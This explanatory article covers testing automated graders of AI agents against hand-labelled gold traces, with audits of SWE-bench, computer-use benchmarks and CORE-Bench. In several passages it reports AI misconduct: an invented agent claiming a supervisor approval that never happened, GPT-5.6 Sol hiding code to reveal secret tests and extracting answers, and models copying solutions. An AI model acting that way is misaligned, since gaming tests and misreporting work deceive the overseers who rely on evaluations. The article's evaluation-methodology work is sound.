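# Testing automated graders against hand-labelled traces

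## Graders, verdicts and gold traces

An automated grader takes the record of what an AI system did and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. The grader may be a short script, a test suite, a set of formal rules, or a second language model with written instructions. Developers use graders because people cannot read every run. A test set may hold hundreds of tasks, and each task needs several attempts because a model's behavior varies between runs. A grader can be wrong, and its output doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. To find the errors, someone has to work out the right verdicts without the grader and compare the two sets.

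### What a trace holds

Most of the systems in question are agents, which are language models that call tools (a database query, a payment function, a web search) in a loop until they finish a task. A trace, sometimes called a transcript or trajectory, is the ordered record of one run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results in the trace, but not the model's internal reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts that reasoning as part of the trace.

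*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) formally defines a trace as a finite sequence of events e₁ … eₙ, each with an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and some data. Events are ordered by when they reached the logging layer, which can differ from the order of their timestamps. Any rule of the form "A before B" depends on this choice of order.

An invented example shows what graders do with such a record. A written rule requires a shop's support agent to verify the customer's identity before any refund, and to get a supervisor's approval through the approval tool before any refund above $100. A customer asks for a $140 refund. The agent looks up the order, verifies the customer's identity, writes that a supervisor has approved the refund, calls the refund function for $140, closes the ticket and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The trace contains no call to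 the approval tool.

### Three kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a script that checks the end state. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the $140 refund, such a script would query two fields, find the ticket resolved and the refund processed, and return a pass. These scripts are fast, cheap to run and reproducible, but they don't check how the agent reached the end state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, point out that an agent which bypasses authorisation gets the same score as one that follows every required step. They re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the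 benchmark had counted as successes. GPT-5 made those judgements and was also one of the three agents tested, which makes the range less reliable, though the team reviewed 131 cases by hand. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, where 48 of 58 traces with a perfect score contained at least one procedural violation.

A monitor applies stated rules to the steps themselves. The term comes from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks single executions of a program against a specification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. It may work online, while the system runs, or offline, on a recording. Ferrando describes the monitor as a state machine. It starts in an initial state, each event moves it to a new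 state, and a function maps the current state to a verdict or to no verdict. A monitor for the refund rule must track whether identity verification has succeeded and whether an approval exists for this order. If no approval has been recorded when the call for $140 arrives, the monitor moves to a violation state and flags the run.

Some traces end too early to show whether the agent complied with a rule. If the rule is "no refund before identity verification" and the recording breaks off after the greeting, no refund has been issued, but the next event might have been one. Leucker and Schallhart argue that two truth values are misleading in such cases and that a monitor needs a third, "inconclusive". Many graders of AI agents return only pass or fail, so a script that searches for violations will pass a truncated run if it finds none.

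A monitor is also limited by what it can see of the run. Ferrando states that the view is sufficient only if obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′), where obs(τ) is what remains of trace τ after filtering and b(τ) is the correct answer for that trace. If two traces look identical after filtering but deserve different verdicts, no monitor with that view can be right about both. Less obviously, if the refund rule required an approval among the last six events, dropping routine lookups from the log would make an old approval appear recent. Kekatos and colleagues encountered a simpler version of this problem when they applied rules such as "no risky action without earlier approval" to published agent recordings. One benchmark's recordings contained no approval events, so the rules flagged every risky type of action and fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs.

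The third kind of grader is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the trace together with instructions or a rubric. Anthropic sketches a rubric for a refund conversation with items such as whether the agent showed empathy, which no script could check, and whether its answer rested on the policy it had retrieved. A judge costs more than code, can return different verdicts on the same input and needs calibration against human graders. On the $140 trace, a judge might search for the approval call and find none, or it might accept the agent's sentence that a supervisor approved. Ferrando insists that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. Anthropic advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, which is similar to the monitor's third verdict.

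In practice developers combine the three, but there is disagreement about how much weight the steps deserve. Anthropic warns that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't anticipate, and it often prefers to grade the result rather than the path. Cao and colleagues want violations to disqualify a run outright. The two positions are closer than they sound, because some steps can vary and others are required. The agent can look up the order before or after it verifies the customer, so a grader that accepts only one sequence enforces a designer's guess about the route. But the supervisor's approval is a requirement in its own right, and a correct end state doesn't make up for its absence.

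### Two ways to be wrong

A grader can pass a faulty trace (a missed fault) or flag a clean one (a false alarm). These terms are clearer than "false negative" and "false positive", whose meanings depend on which result counts as positive. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failed test reported as passed. Someone running a benchmark who treats success as the positive result would call the same error a false positive.

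A grader that passes every trace raises no false alarms, and one that flags every trace misses no faults, so a figure for one error means little without the other. How much each error matters depends on how the verdicts are used.

One use is ranking models. Let p be the share of an agent's runs that are truly clean, f the chance that the grader flags a clean run and m the chance that it passes a faulty one. The agent's measured pass rate is then

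p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m.

If a grader has the same false-alarm rate f and miss rate m for agents A and B, the measured gap between them is (p_A − p_B)(1 − f − m), where p_A and p_B are their true rates of clean runs. The errors shrink the gap but preserve the order as long as f + m is below 1. Error rates that differ between agents can reverse the order. Suppose A is clean in 70% of runs and B in 60%. The grader raises no false alarms and catches all of A's faults, but it catches only half of B's because they tend to leave the database in the right state. A then scores 70% and B scores 80%. Cao and colleagues found that models do differ in the kinds of faults they commit. One model concentrated 78% of its violations in misstating or breaking policy, while another spread its errors widely. The ranking of the models changed once the corrupt runs were disqualified.

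When a grader's verdict decides whether a version is released, a missed fault reaches users and a false alarm holds up a sound version. False alarms are a particular problem in regression suites, which check that an agent still handles what it used to handle. Anthropic recommends keeping the pass rate of these suites near 100% so that any decline signals a break, but a few false alarms can lower the pass rate just as a broken agent would.

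The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a developer turns verdicts into rewards and adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. If the grader misses a fault, training reinforces it, and a false alarm discourages correct behaviour. A one-sided test set can also skew the model's behaviour, even when every verdict is right. Anthropic gives the example of an agent tested only on questions where it should search the web, which may end up searching for almost everything.

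### The test oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty decades before AI agents existed. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains it with a function that should return true for leap years. A test has an input (1900), a program, an output (say, false) and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The first three are easy to arrange, but the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so a tester who remembers only that leap years are divisible by four would report a fault in a correct program.

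Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978 and give definitions that also apply to graders. A test oracle D takes a record, a, of what the system received and did, and accepts or rejects it. The ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that it accepts only correct behaviour and so misses no faults. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it accepts all correct behaviour and so raises no false alarms. Barr and colleagues add that real oracles cannot in general have both properties, and that nobody can know G except in trivial cases. When there is no specification that a machine can check, a person is the last source of oracle information.

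A grader is a test oracle for an agent, so testing the grader requires another oracle. If that oracle is a second grader, it needs testing too. In practice, the final oracle is people carefully applying a written rule. They can make mistakes, and they may also disagree when nobody has made one. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground-truth oracle for a software system, because one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's or from a user's. The paper adds that a tester does not need a full specification, only to know whether a given test should have passed on a given version.

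### Gold traces and gold labels

Testing a grader requires settling the correct verdicts for a chosen set of traces, not for every possible run. A gold trace is a trace whose correct verdict someone has fixed independently of the grader under test, and that verdict is its gold label. Independence is essential. If the labeller saw the grader's output first, or reused its code to look for approvals, some of the agreement between the two comes from how the labels were made and is not evidence that either is right.

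A gold label is often very good evidence of the right verdict, but it can be wrong. When the grader and the label disagree, the grader or the labeller may have erred, or the rule may not decide the case. For example, suppose the support agent pays the $140 as two refunds of $70. The written rule requires approval for "any refund above $100", and two careful people could disagree about whether it applies. Anthropic sets a useful standard that two domain experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a task, and treats failure to meet it as a reason to rewrite the task. Experts can still agree on a wrong verdict if they misread the task in the same way.

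### Three questions about a grader

The split refund also separates two questions that people often confuse: whether the grader follows its rule, and whether the rule captures what people care about. A monitor that checks each refund against the $100 limit follows the literal rule when it passes both payments. The shop's owner, who wanted a second check on large sums, would object to the rule itself. A rule can also fail a run that produced a good result. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline policy while booking a flight in τ²-bench. The run failed the test as written, though the company considers the result better for the customer than the expected one. A grader can match every gold label even when the rule misses what people care about, because whoever derived the labels applied the same rule.

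The remaining question is whether the grader gives the same verdict twice. A deterministic script will, but an LLM judge's consistency has to be measured, and a good result is easy to over-interpret. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, many of them on a task where the judge picks the better of two answers. It measured test-retest reliability, which is how often a judge agrees with itself on repeated runs. It also measured position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and calculating how far the share of wins for one position was from one half. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, had reliability of at least 0.95 but position biases of 0.125 and 0.192. Both results are possible together because a judge that always picks the first answer agrees with itself perfectly without evaluating either answer. Choosing between two answers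 differs from passing or failing a trace, so the figures may not transfer, but a judge that grades traces can also be consistent without being accurate.

People test graders in four main ways. They compare the grader's verdicts with gold labels and count both kinds of error. They make mutants, which are copies of the grader with deliberate changes, and see whether any verdict on the gold traces changes. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this to his own checker after an outsider showed that it could report success on evidence it had never examined. They also plant known faults in clean traces and see which ones the grader flags. Finally, they audit the gold labels, since a wrong label can make a good grader look bad or hide a fault in a poor one.

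## What audits of existing graders have found

Most of the evidence on grader errors comes from benchmarks that developers had already relied on for months or years. Auditors usually check the verdicts because the scores look odd, such as when strong models keep failing the same tasks or progress stalls near the top. They then read the failed runs. This is a sensible way to find errors, but failed runs can reveal false alarms but not missed faults. The error rate in a sample chosen because it looked suspicious is also likely to be higher than in the whole benchmark.

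### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader is a test suite. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others passed before and should still pass. A patch succeeds only if every test passes, and the model never sees the tests.

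In 2024 OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three engineers to a problem, and keeping 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any defect they reported. The reviewers found material defects in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

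The most common defect, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for work that the description doesn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one missing root in a function, but the original change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

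The errors OpenAI describes are overwhelmingly false alarms. The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. If the engineers judged correctly, 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

These defects don't affect all models equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes. A model trained on the project's later history can therefore pass a test that rejects sound patches from a model that wasn't. The false-alarm rate then differs between models, which is when grader errors can reverse a ranking.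 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found the opposite problem, in which tests passed patches that maintainers would reject. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the 12 projects. Without being told who had written each patch, they reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only about 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the results to that baseline. After this adjustment, roughly half of the test-passing AI patches would still not have been merged.

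Only some of those rejections are grader errors. If a patch leaves the issue unsolved or breaks other code, the test suite has missed a fault. But maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, which the tests weren't meant to check. In those cases the grader correctly applied a rule narrower than the maintainers' standard. METR adds that the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't have produced acceptable patches.

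METR also looked for false alarms among the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on one issue (3.7%). This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted problems with defects among those that a strong model kept failing, while METR counted issues on which the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. A defective test causes a false alarm only when a model writes a valid patch that fails it. METR's criterion was also strict, since about a third of the human patches didn't meet it, and 27 issues are too few to support a firm rate.

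### SWE-bench Pro

Criticism of the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, began a day after OpenAI recommended it. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks, in which Anthropic's model Claude did much of the analysis. The audit very often found tests that were too lenient. One task asks for users to be able to register with only an invitation token and no email address, but every test of the feature supplies an email address, so a patch that still required one would pass. The post also describes a test with the wrong expected result. The test checks whether the number 3 "is not one of" the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The operator should return true, but the test expects false because it came from a version of the project in which the operator was broken. The method was informal, but drawing tasks at random gave the audit a chance to find faults that had been missed.

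OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter used the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests to flag 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI's headline estimate is about 30%.

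That estimate is OpenAI's own and has not been independently checked. The two counts also aren't fully independent of each other, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first view. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the total leaves out any defects there. Outside estimates are similar but measure different things. A commenter on the forum post who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the trials it reviewed.

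Some correct fixes fail SWE-bench Pro because of overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, while some incomplete fixes pass because the tests barely cover the requested feature. OpenAI's engineers judged low coverage to be the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks; in the agent review, the share was only 4.1%. Both shares seem low compared with the forum post's account, perhaps because the filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few of them.

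OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped it because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied patch may be correct, so better tests of the final code would not catch the copying. A reviewer would have to look at the trace to see where the patch came from.

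*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed tasks flagged for such defects from five benchmarks, including both of these, and recalculated each model's pass rate. The average pass rate rose on all five, and it rose further when tasks with minor defects were removed as well as those with major ones. False alarms would also produce that pattern, as would an auditor that tends to flag difficult tasks. The paper checks whether agents' failures drove the extra flags from its trace-reading auditor.

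### Computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate a browser or desktop by clicking and typing, often guided by screenshots. Their graders are mostly scripts that check an answer, a web address or the final state of the machine. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 public traces from five benchmarks. They sampled only runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures, using a seeded random procedure to spread the sample across benchmarks and agents. They did not select traces for any other sign of a grading error, so their result is closer to a general false-alarm figure than one drawn from problems that agents repeatedly fail.

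Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, labelled every trace without seeing each other's answers. Both had the same written codebook and the full record of reasoning, actions and screenshots. They agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts but less often on why an agent had failed, which left 74 traces with some disagreement. Two groups of people then labelled those 74, and 30 of the 76 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Where the two groups agreed, their label became final, and a majority vote decided the rest. The labels for the other 46 traces came only from the two models.

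Of the 150 recorded failures, 122 were real failures by the agent. In another 16, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. Seven tasks were impossible to complete as supplied, and five traces held too little evidence to decide.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Agent failed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
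| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The causes differed between benchmarks. WebArena's answer matching marked an agent wrong even though it had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts. OSWorld's state checkers rejected valid solutions that used a different method, and one of its tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one search for a restaurant ended at a search-engine error followed by a CAPTCHA. Marking that run as a failure is accurate, since the agent didn't find the answer, but it isn't evidence about the agent's ability. WorkArena's checks of database records had no detected errors in 24 runs, which is encouraging, but the sample is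 too small to establish that the checks are sound.

Together the rejected and broken cases make up 15.3% of the recorded failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The interval accounts for the sampling of traces but not for differences in the labellers' judgement, which varied a good deal. On the 104 traces that everyone labelled, one model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, the other model marked 13.5%, and the two human groups marked 13.5% and 20.2%. These traces are harder than average because they include every one on which the models disagreed. The labels also depended on the evidence in the trace. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

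The audit sampled no passing runs, so it doesn't cover faults the grader missed. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the test set *AJ-Bench* partly from OSWorld runs, starting with both passes and failures. They considered OSWorld's scripts liable to mislabel runs and inspected each OSWorld trace by hand before using its label.

### Repairing the grader

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper and asks it to run the code and answer questions about the results. In late 2025 the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better with different software around it and that some of the grading was wrong. The team confirmed both points in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

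Switching from the team's own agent software to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, raised the score from 42% to 78%. Grading repairs then raised it to 95%, with no change in what the agent had done. One fault came from how the team allowed for noise. It had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval around the results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval left no room for small floating-point differences, and the grader failed an answer that was effectively correct. Other questions were vague enough to have a second valid reading. The team checked the answers to the eight affected tasks by hand and marked them correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online.

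The grading faults went unnoticed at first because the best agents scored only around 20% when the team built the benchmark, and most of their failures were real. The faults showed up once an agent could solve the tasks, sometimes by a correct method that the team hadn't expected. A grader that works well enough on weak agents can therefore become the main source of failures for strong ones. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated score only for the top entry, which rose from 77.78% to 95.5%. Some of the other agents may have lost points to the same faults, so 95.5% isn't directly comparable with their automatic scores.

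Graders can also make equally crude errors by passing responses that should fail. According to the same account, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes.

More recent benchmarks also have this problem. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests whether agents can do physics research, each task's writers examined three runs by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they had at the time, and explained its failures. Reviewers then checked the explanations against the traces. Here too, the reviewers were looking for explanations of failures, and the errors they found were false alarms, in which the grader had failed correct results. The published pass rate was therefore too low. According to the paper, such defects arise partly because some task writers design graders to keep pass rates low, to the point where a human expert's correct solution may fail.

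*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the published files of two carefully maintained leaderboards, the one that hosts CORE-Bench and the one for τ²-bench. A correct and openly announced fix to a grader changed the order of the models. In another case, a newer version of the grading code misread the mode of four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. Liu recommends pinning the grader's version and publishing a list of what changes whenever someone regrades old runs. The audit also found archived traces in which actions written by the grader appear as the agent's, so anyone labelling such a trace by hand could blame the agent for a step it never took.

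### How to score a run that cheated

In the cases so far, most people would agree on the right verdict once they had seen the evidence. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) faced a choice that the evidence alone couldn't settle. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had run on its usual agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

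METR normally marks runs that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If those runs count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Dropping them gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and widens the interval to 13 to 11,400 hours.

The choice of grading rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and the other two estimates lie outside the confidence interval around the first. An interval calculated under one rule doesn't include the uncertainty about which rule is right. The choice also changes the model's rank. *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, from The Decoder, notes that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol is either somewhat below it or far above it, depending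 on the rule. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so any estimate in this range is unreliable.

There is a good case for the standard rule, because a model that reads the answer hasn't done the task, and a grader that passes the run has missed a fault. But marking the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, since a run that took the shortcut doesn't show whether an honest attempt would have worked. The rule also depends on METR noticing the cheating, and any cheating it missed still counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

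## How a gold trace is made

A verdict on a trace is right or wrong only under a particular rule. METR, for example, had to decide how to treat cheating before it could say whether a run had succeeded. Whoever makes the gold traces therefore writes the rule first, then chooses traces, derives each verdict without seeing the grader's, records the reason for it, and freezes the set.

### Writing a rule that two people read alike

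Suppose the shop from the earlier example also has a rule that the agent may refund an order only if it checked that order's eligibility at most three steps earlier. Two careful people could apply this rule differently. One might count every message as a step, and the other only tool calls. They might also disagree about whether a check counts if it came back "not eligible". These questions are easy to answer, but someone has to answer them before the labelling starts.

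Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, use a sentence pattern that helps. They studied skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, and turned them into constraints of the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)". Human auditors split any constraint that combined several requirements. The "when" part tells a labeller whether the rule applies, and the "shall" part what to look for. In this form the refund rule reads:

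*When the agent refunds an order, it shall have completed an eligibility check of the same order one, two or three steps earlier.*

Each tool call is one step, numbered from 1, and messages don't count as steps. Any completed check satisfies the rule, whatever its result. A separate rule covers refunds of ineligible orders. In symbols, a trace complies if for every refund of an order o at step j there is a completed check of o at some step i with 1 ≤ j − i ≤ 3.

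The words "refund" and "check" need definitions too, since a real system may have several functions that move money. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types by keywords in their names. The keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched unrelated Slack tools. Their corrected sorting exactly matched hand labels for 47 of 54 tool names. A written list of the functions that count as refunds would avoid such errors.

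The simplest test of the wording is to have two people label the same traces separately. Tan and colleagues did this for 359 pairs of a constraint and a trace, and the two labellers agreed on 343 of them (95.5%, not corrected for chance agreement). Of the 16 disagreements, 7 were about whether the constraint applied at all and 9 were about whether the agent had complied. Counting the two kinds separately shows whether to rewrite the part of a rule that defines when it applies or the part that defines compliance.

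### Five gold traces for the refund rule

The traces below omit only lookups of delivery dates, which neither check eligibility nor refund anything. Each run ends at its last listed step.

| Trace | Calls | Steps where a check would count | Gold label | Grader mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check A at 1, refund A at 2 | 1 | Pass | Flags every refund |
| 2 | Check A at 1, refund A at 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Pass | Allows only two steps |
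| 3 | Check A at 1, refund A at 5 | 2, 3, 4 | Fail | Allows four steps, or has no limit |
| 4 | Check A at 1, refund B at 2 | 1 | Fail | Accepts a check of any order |
| 5 | Refund A at 1, check A at 2 | None | Fail | Ignores which call came first |

To label a trace by hand, the labeller finds each refund, lists the steps where a check would count, and looks for a check of the same order at one of them. In trace 2 the refund is at step 4, so a check at step 1, 2 or 3 would count. The agent checked order A at step 1, so the trace passes. In trace 3 the refund is at step 5, so a check at step 2, 3 or 4 would count. Those steps contain only delivery lookups, so the trace fails. Listing the steps takes longer than subtracting step numbers, but it makes a miscount easier to spot.

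In trace 4 the agent checks the wrong order immediately before the refund. In trace 5 it checks the right order at step 2, but the refund at step 1 has already broken the rule, and a later check can't undo that.

The traces can also be compared in pairs. Traces 2 and 3 differ by a single lookup, traces 1 and 4 only in which order the agent refunded, and traces 1 and 5 only in the sequence of the same two calls. If a grader gives both traces in a pair the same verdict, it probably mishandled the one detail that differs. The error would be much harder to locate with two long, unrelated traces.

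### Choosing the rest of the set

Five traces cover the clauses of this rule, but a grader could pass all five and still have faults in how it remembers events. Some further traces would catch these:

- Check A at 1, check B at 2, refund A at 3. This passes, but a grader that remembers only the latest check would flag it.
- Check A at 1, check A at 5, refund A at 6. This also passes, but a grader that remembers only the first check would flag it.
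- Check A at 1, refund A at 2, refund A at 6. This fails because of the second refund, which a grader that stops after the first would miss.

A gold trace that tests a limit has to fall close to that limit. Kekatos and colleagues wrote short logs for a rule that allows a data export only within 24 hours of consent. The export passes when consent came 12 hours earlier, fails at 48 hours, and passes again if the person renewed consent 10 hours before. The logs were meant to show that the verdict can depend on elapsed time alone. They would be too coarse as gold traces, because a monitor with a 36-hour limit would return the same three verdicts. Logs at 24 hours and just over would distinguish the two limits.

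Near-identical pairs can also come from realistic runs. Kekatos and colleagues describe a pair in which a banking agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while in the attacked run it goes to an account that appears only in the text of a malicious email. The sequence of calls is the same, so a grader has to check where the account number came from.

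Makers of gold sets often put too much effort into faulty traces and too little into unusual correct ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write graders for 222 tasks and tested them on 4,993 hidden cases. These included a reference solution for each task, near misses, deliberate attacks and 1,344 valid variants, which reach a correct result in another way or present it differently. For all 19 models in the main comparison, the graders were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted on average 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. On one booking task, a grader rejected all seven valid solutions because it expected a different text format, while another accepted all seven. Both rejected all 20 invalid solutions, so they would have scored the same on a set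 of only faulty cases.

### Why the set also needs a random sample

Constructed traces test a grader's logic, but they can't show how often it errs in use, because whoever built the set chose how many traces of each kind to include. A grader that gets four of the five refund traces right scores 80%. Adding ten more traces like trace 1 would raise the score to 93% without any change to the grader.

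*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies errors that arise when several agents share data, for example when one agent acts on a value that another has since changed. Khan scripted one scenario for each of four errors, plus three controls meant to be free of errors, and also ran live agents on three workloads. The outdated-value error occurred in 100%, 35% and 1% of live sessions on the three workloads. The rate was 100% on one workload because its design made both agents read the document before either wrote to it. Khan presents the rates as a check that the detector can tell the workloads apart and makes no claim about how common the error is in deployed systems.

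Estimating a grader's error rates requires a random sample of the traces it will grade, including runs that it passes. Anthropic recommends starting an evaluation with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Those failures are a good source of test cases, but neither known failures nor constructed traces are a random sample.

The sample also has to represent the traces the grader will judge. Tan and colleagues labelled 359 pairs, all using traces from the agent with the highest pass rate. They then applied their LLM judge to four other agents, whose traces may contain different mistakes. The sample also has to be larger when faults are rare. If 5% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 359 contains about 18 faulty traces, which is very few for estimating how many faults the grader misses.

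One remedy is to select more faulty traces on purpose. The test set built by Shi and colleagues keeps up to three successful and three failed runs for each database or file task. Such balancing does little harm to estimates of sensitivity and specificity if the chosen failures and successes are each typical of their kind. For desktop tasks, however, the team deliberately picked some long successes and short failures so that a judge couldn't guess the verdict from the length, and the selected runs are therefore no longer typical. The random sample and the selected cases are best kept in separate files and reported separately.

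### Deriving verdicts without the grader

The labeller should work from the written rule and the trace, without seeing the grader's verdict or its code. A person who writes both the grader and the gold traces can easily carry the same misunderstanding into both. A similar problem arose in Yin and colleagues' study, where each agent wrote the tests for its own grader. In one task about a customer closing a credit card, the grader's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of past disputes. The agent's test cases left out the same lookup, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. All nine valid solutions in the hidden set used the lookup, and the grader rejected every one.

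Test cases from outside the design team matter because a grader that catches every case its designers construct can still miss cases from another source. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested its grading software on deliberately corrupted records of agent runs. The software rejected all 26 records that the designers had worked out from the rules alone, but only 25 of 39 in an externally generated set.

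Each gold label needs a reason and a deciding step, which is the step that settled the verdict. The entry for trace 3 might read: "Refund of A at step 5. A check would count at steps 2, 3 or 4, and all three are delivery lookups. The check at step 1 is too early. Fail at step 5." Another person can confirm this in a few seconds, and if the label is wrong, the entry shows where the reasoning failed. Tan and colleagues required concrete evidence of this kind, such as a tool call or the state of a file.

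Labellers need a convention for where to mark a missing action, because no step in the trace contains it. If an agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, the fault could be marked at the refund or at the point where the check should have happened. When a run stops too early, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) marks the fault at the last completed step, so a judge that names the missing next step gets no credit for locating it. Either convention works if the grader's instructions state it.

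The labeller may also have a fuller record than the grader. Yin and colleagues check that no two cases within a task give the grader identical information but carry opposite labels. If the refund log omitted order numbers, traces 1 and 4 would fail that check. The person testing the grader would then have to add the order numbers to the grader's input or report that the grader can't enforce that clause.

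### Traces that end too soon

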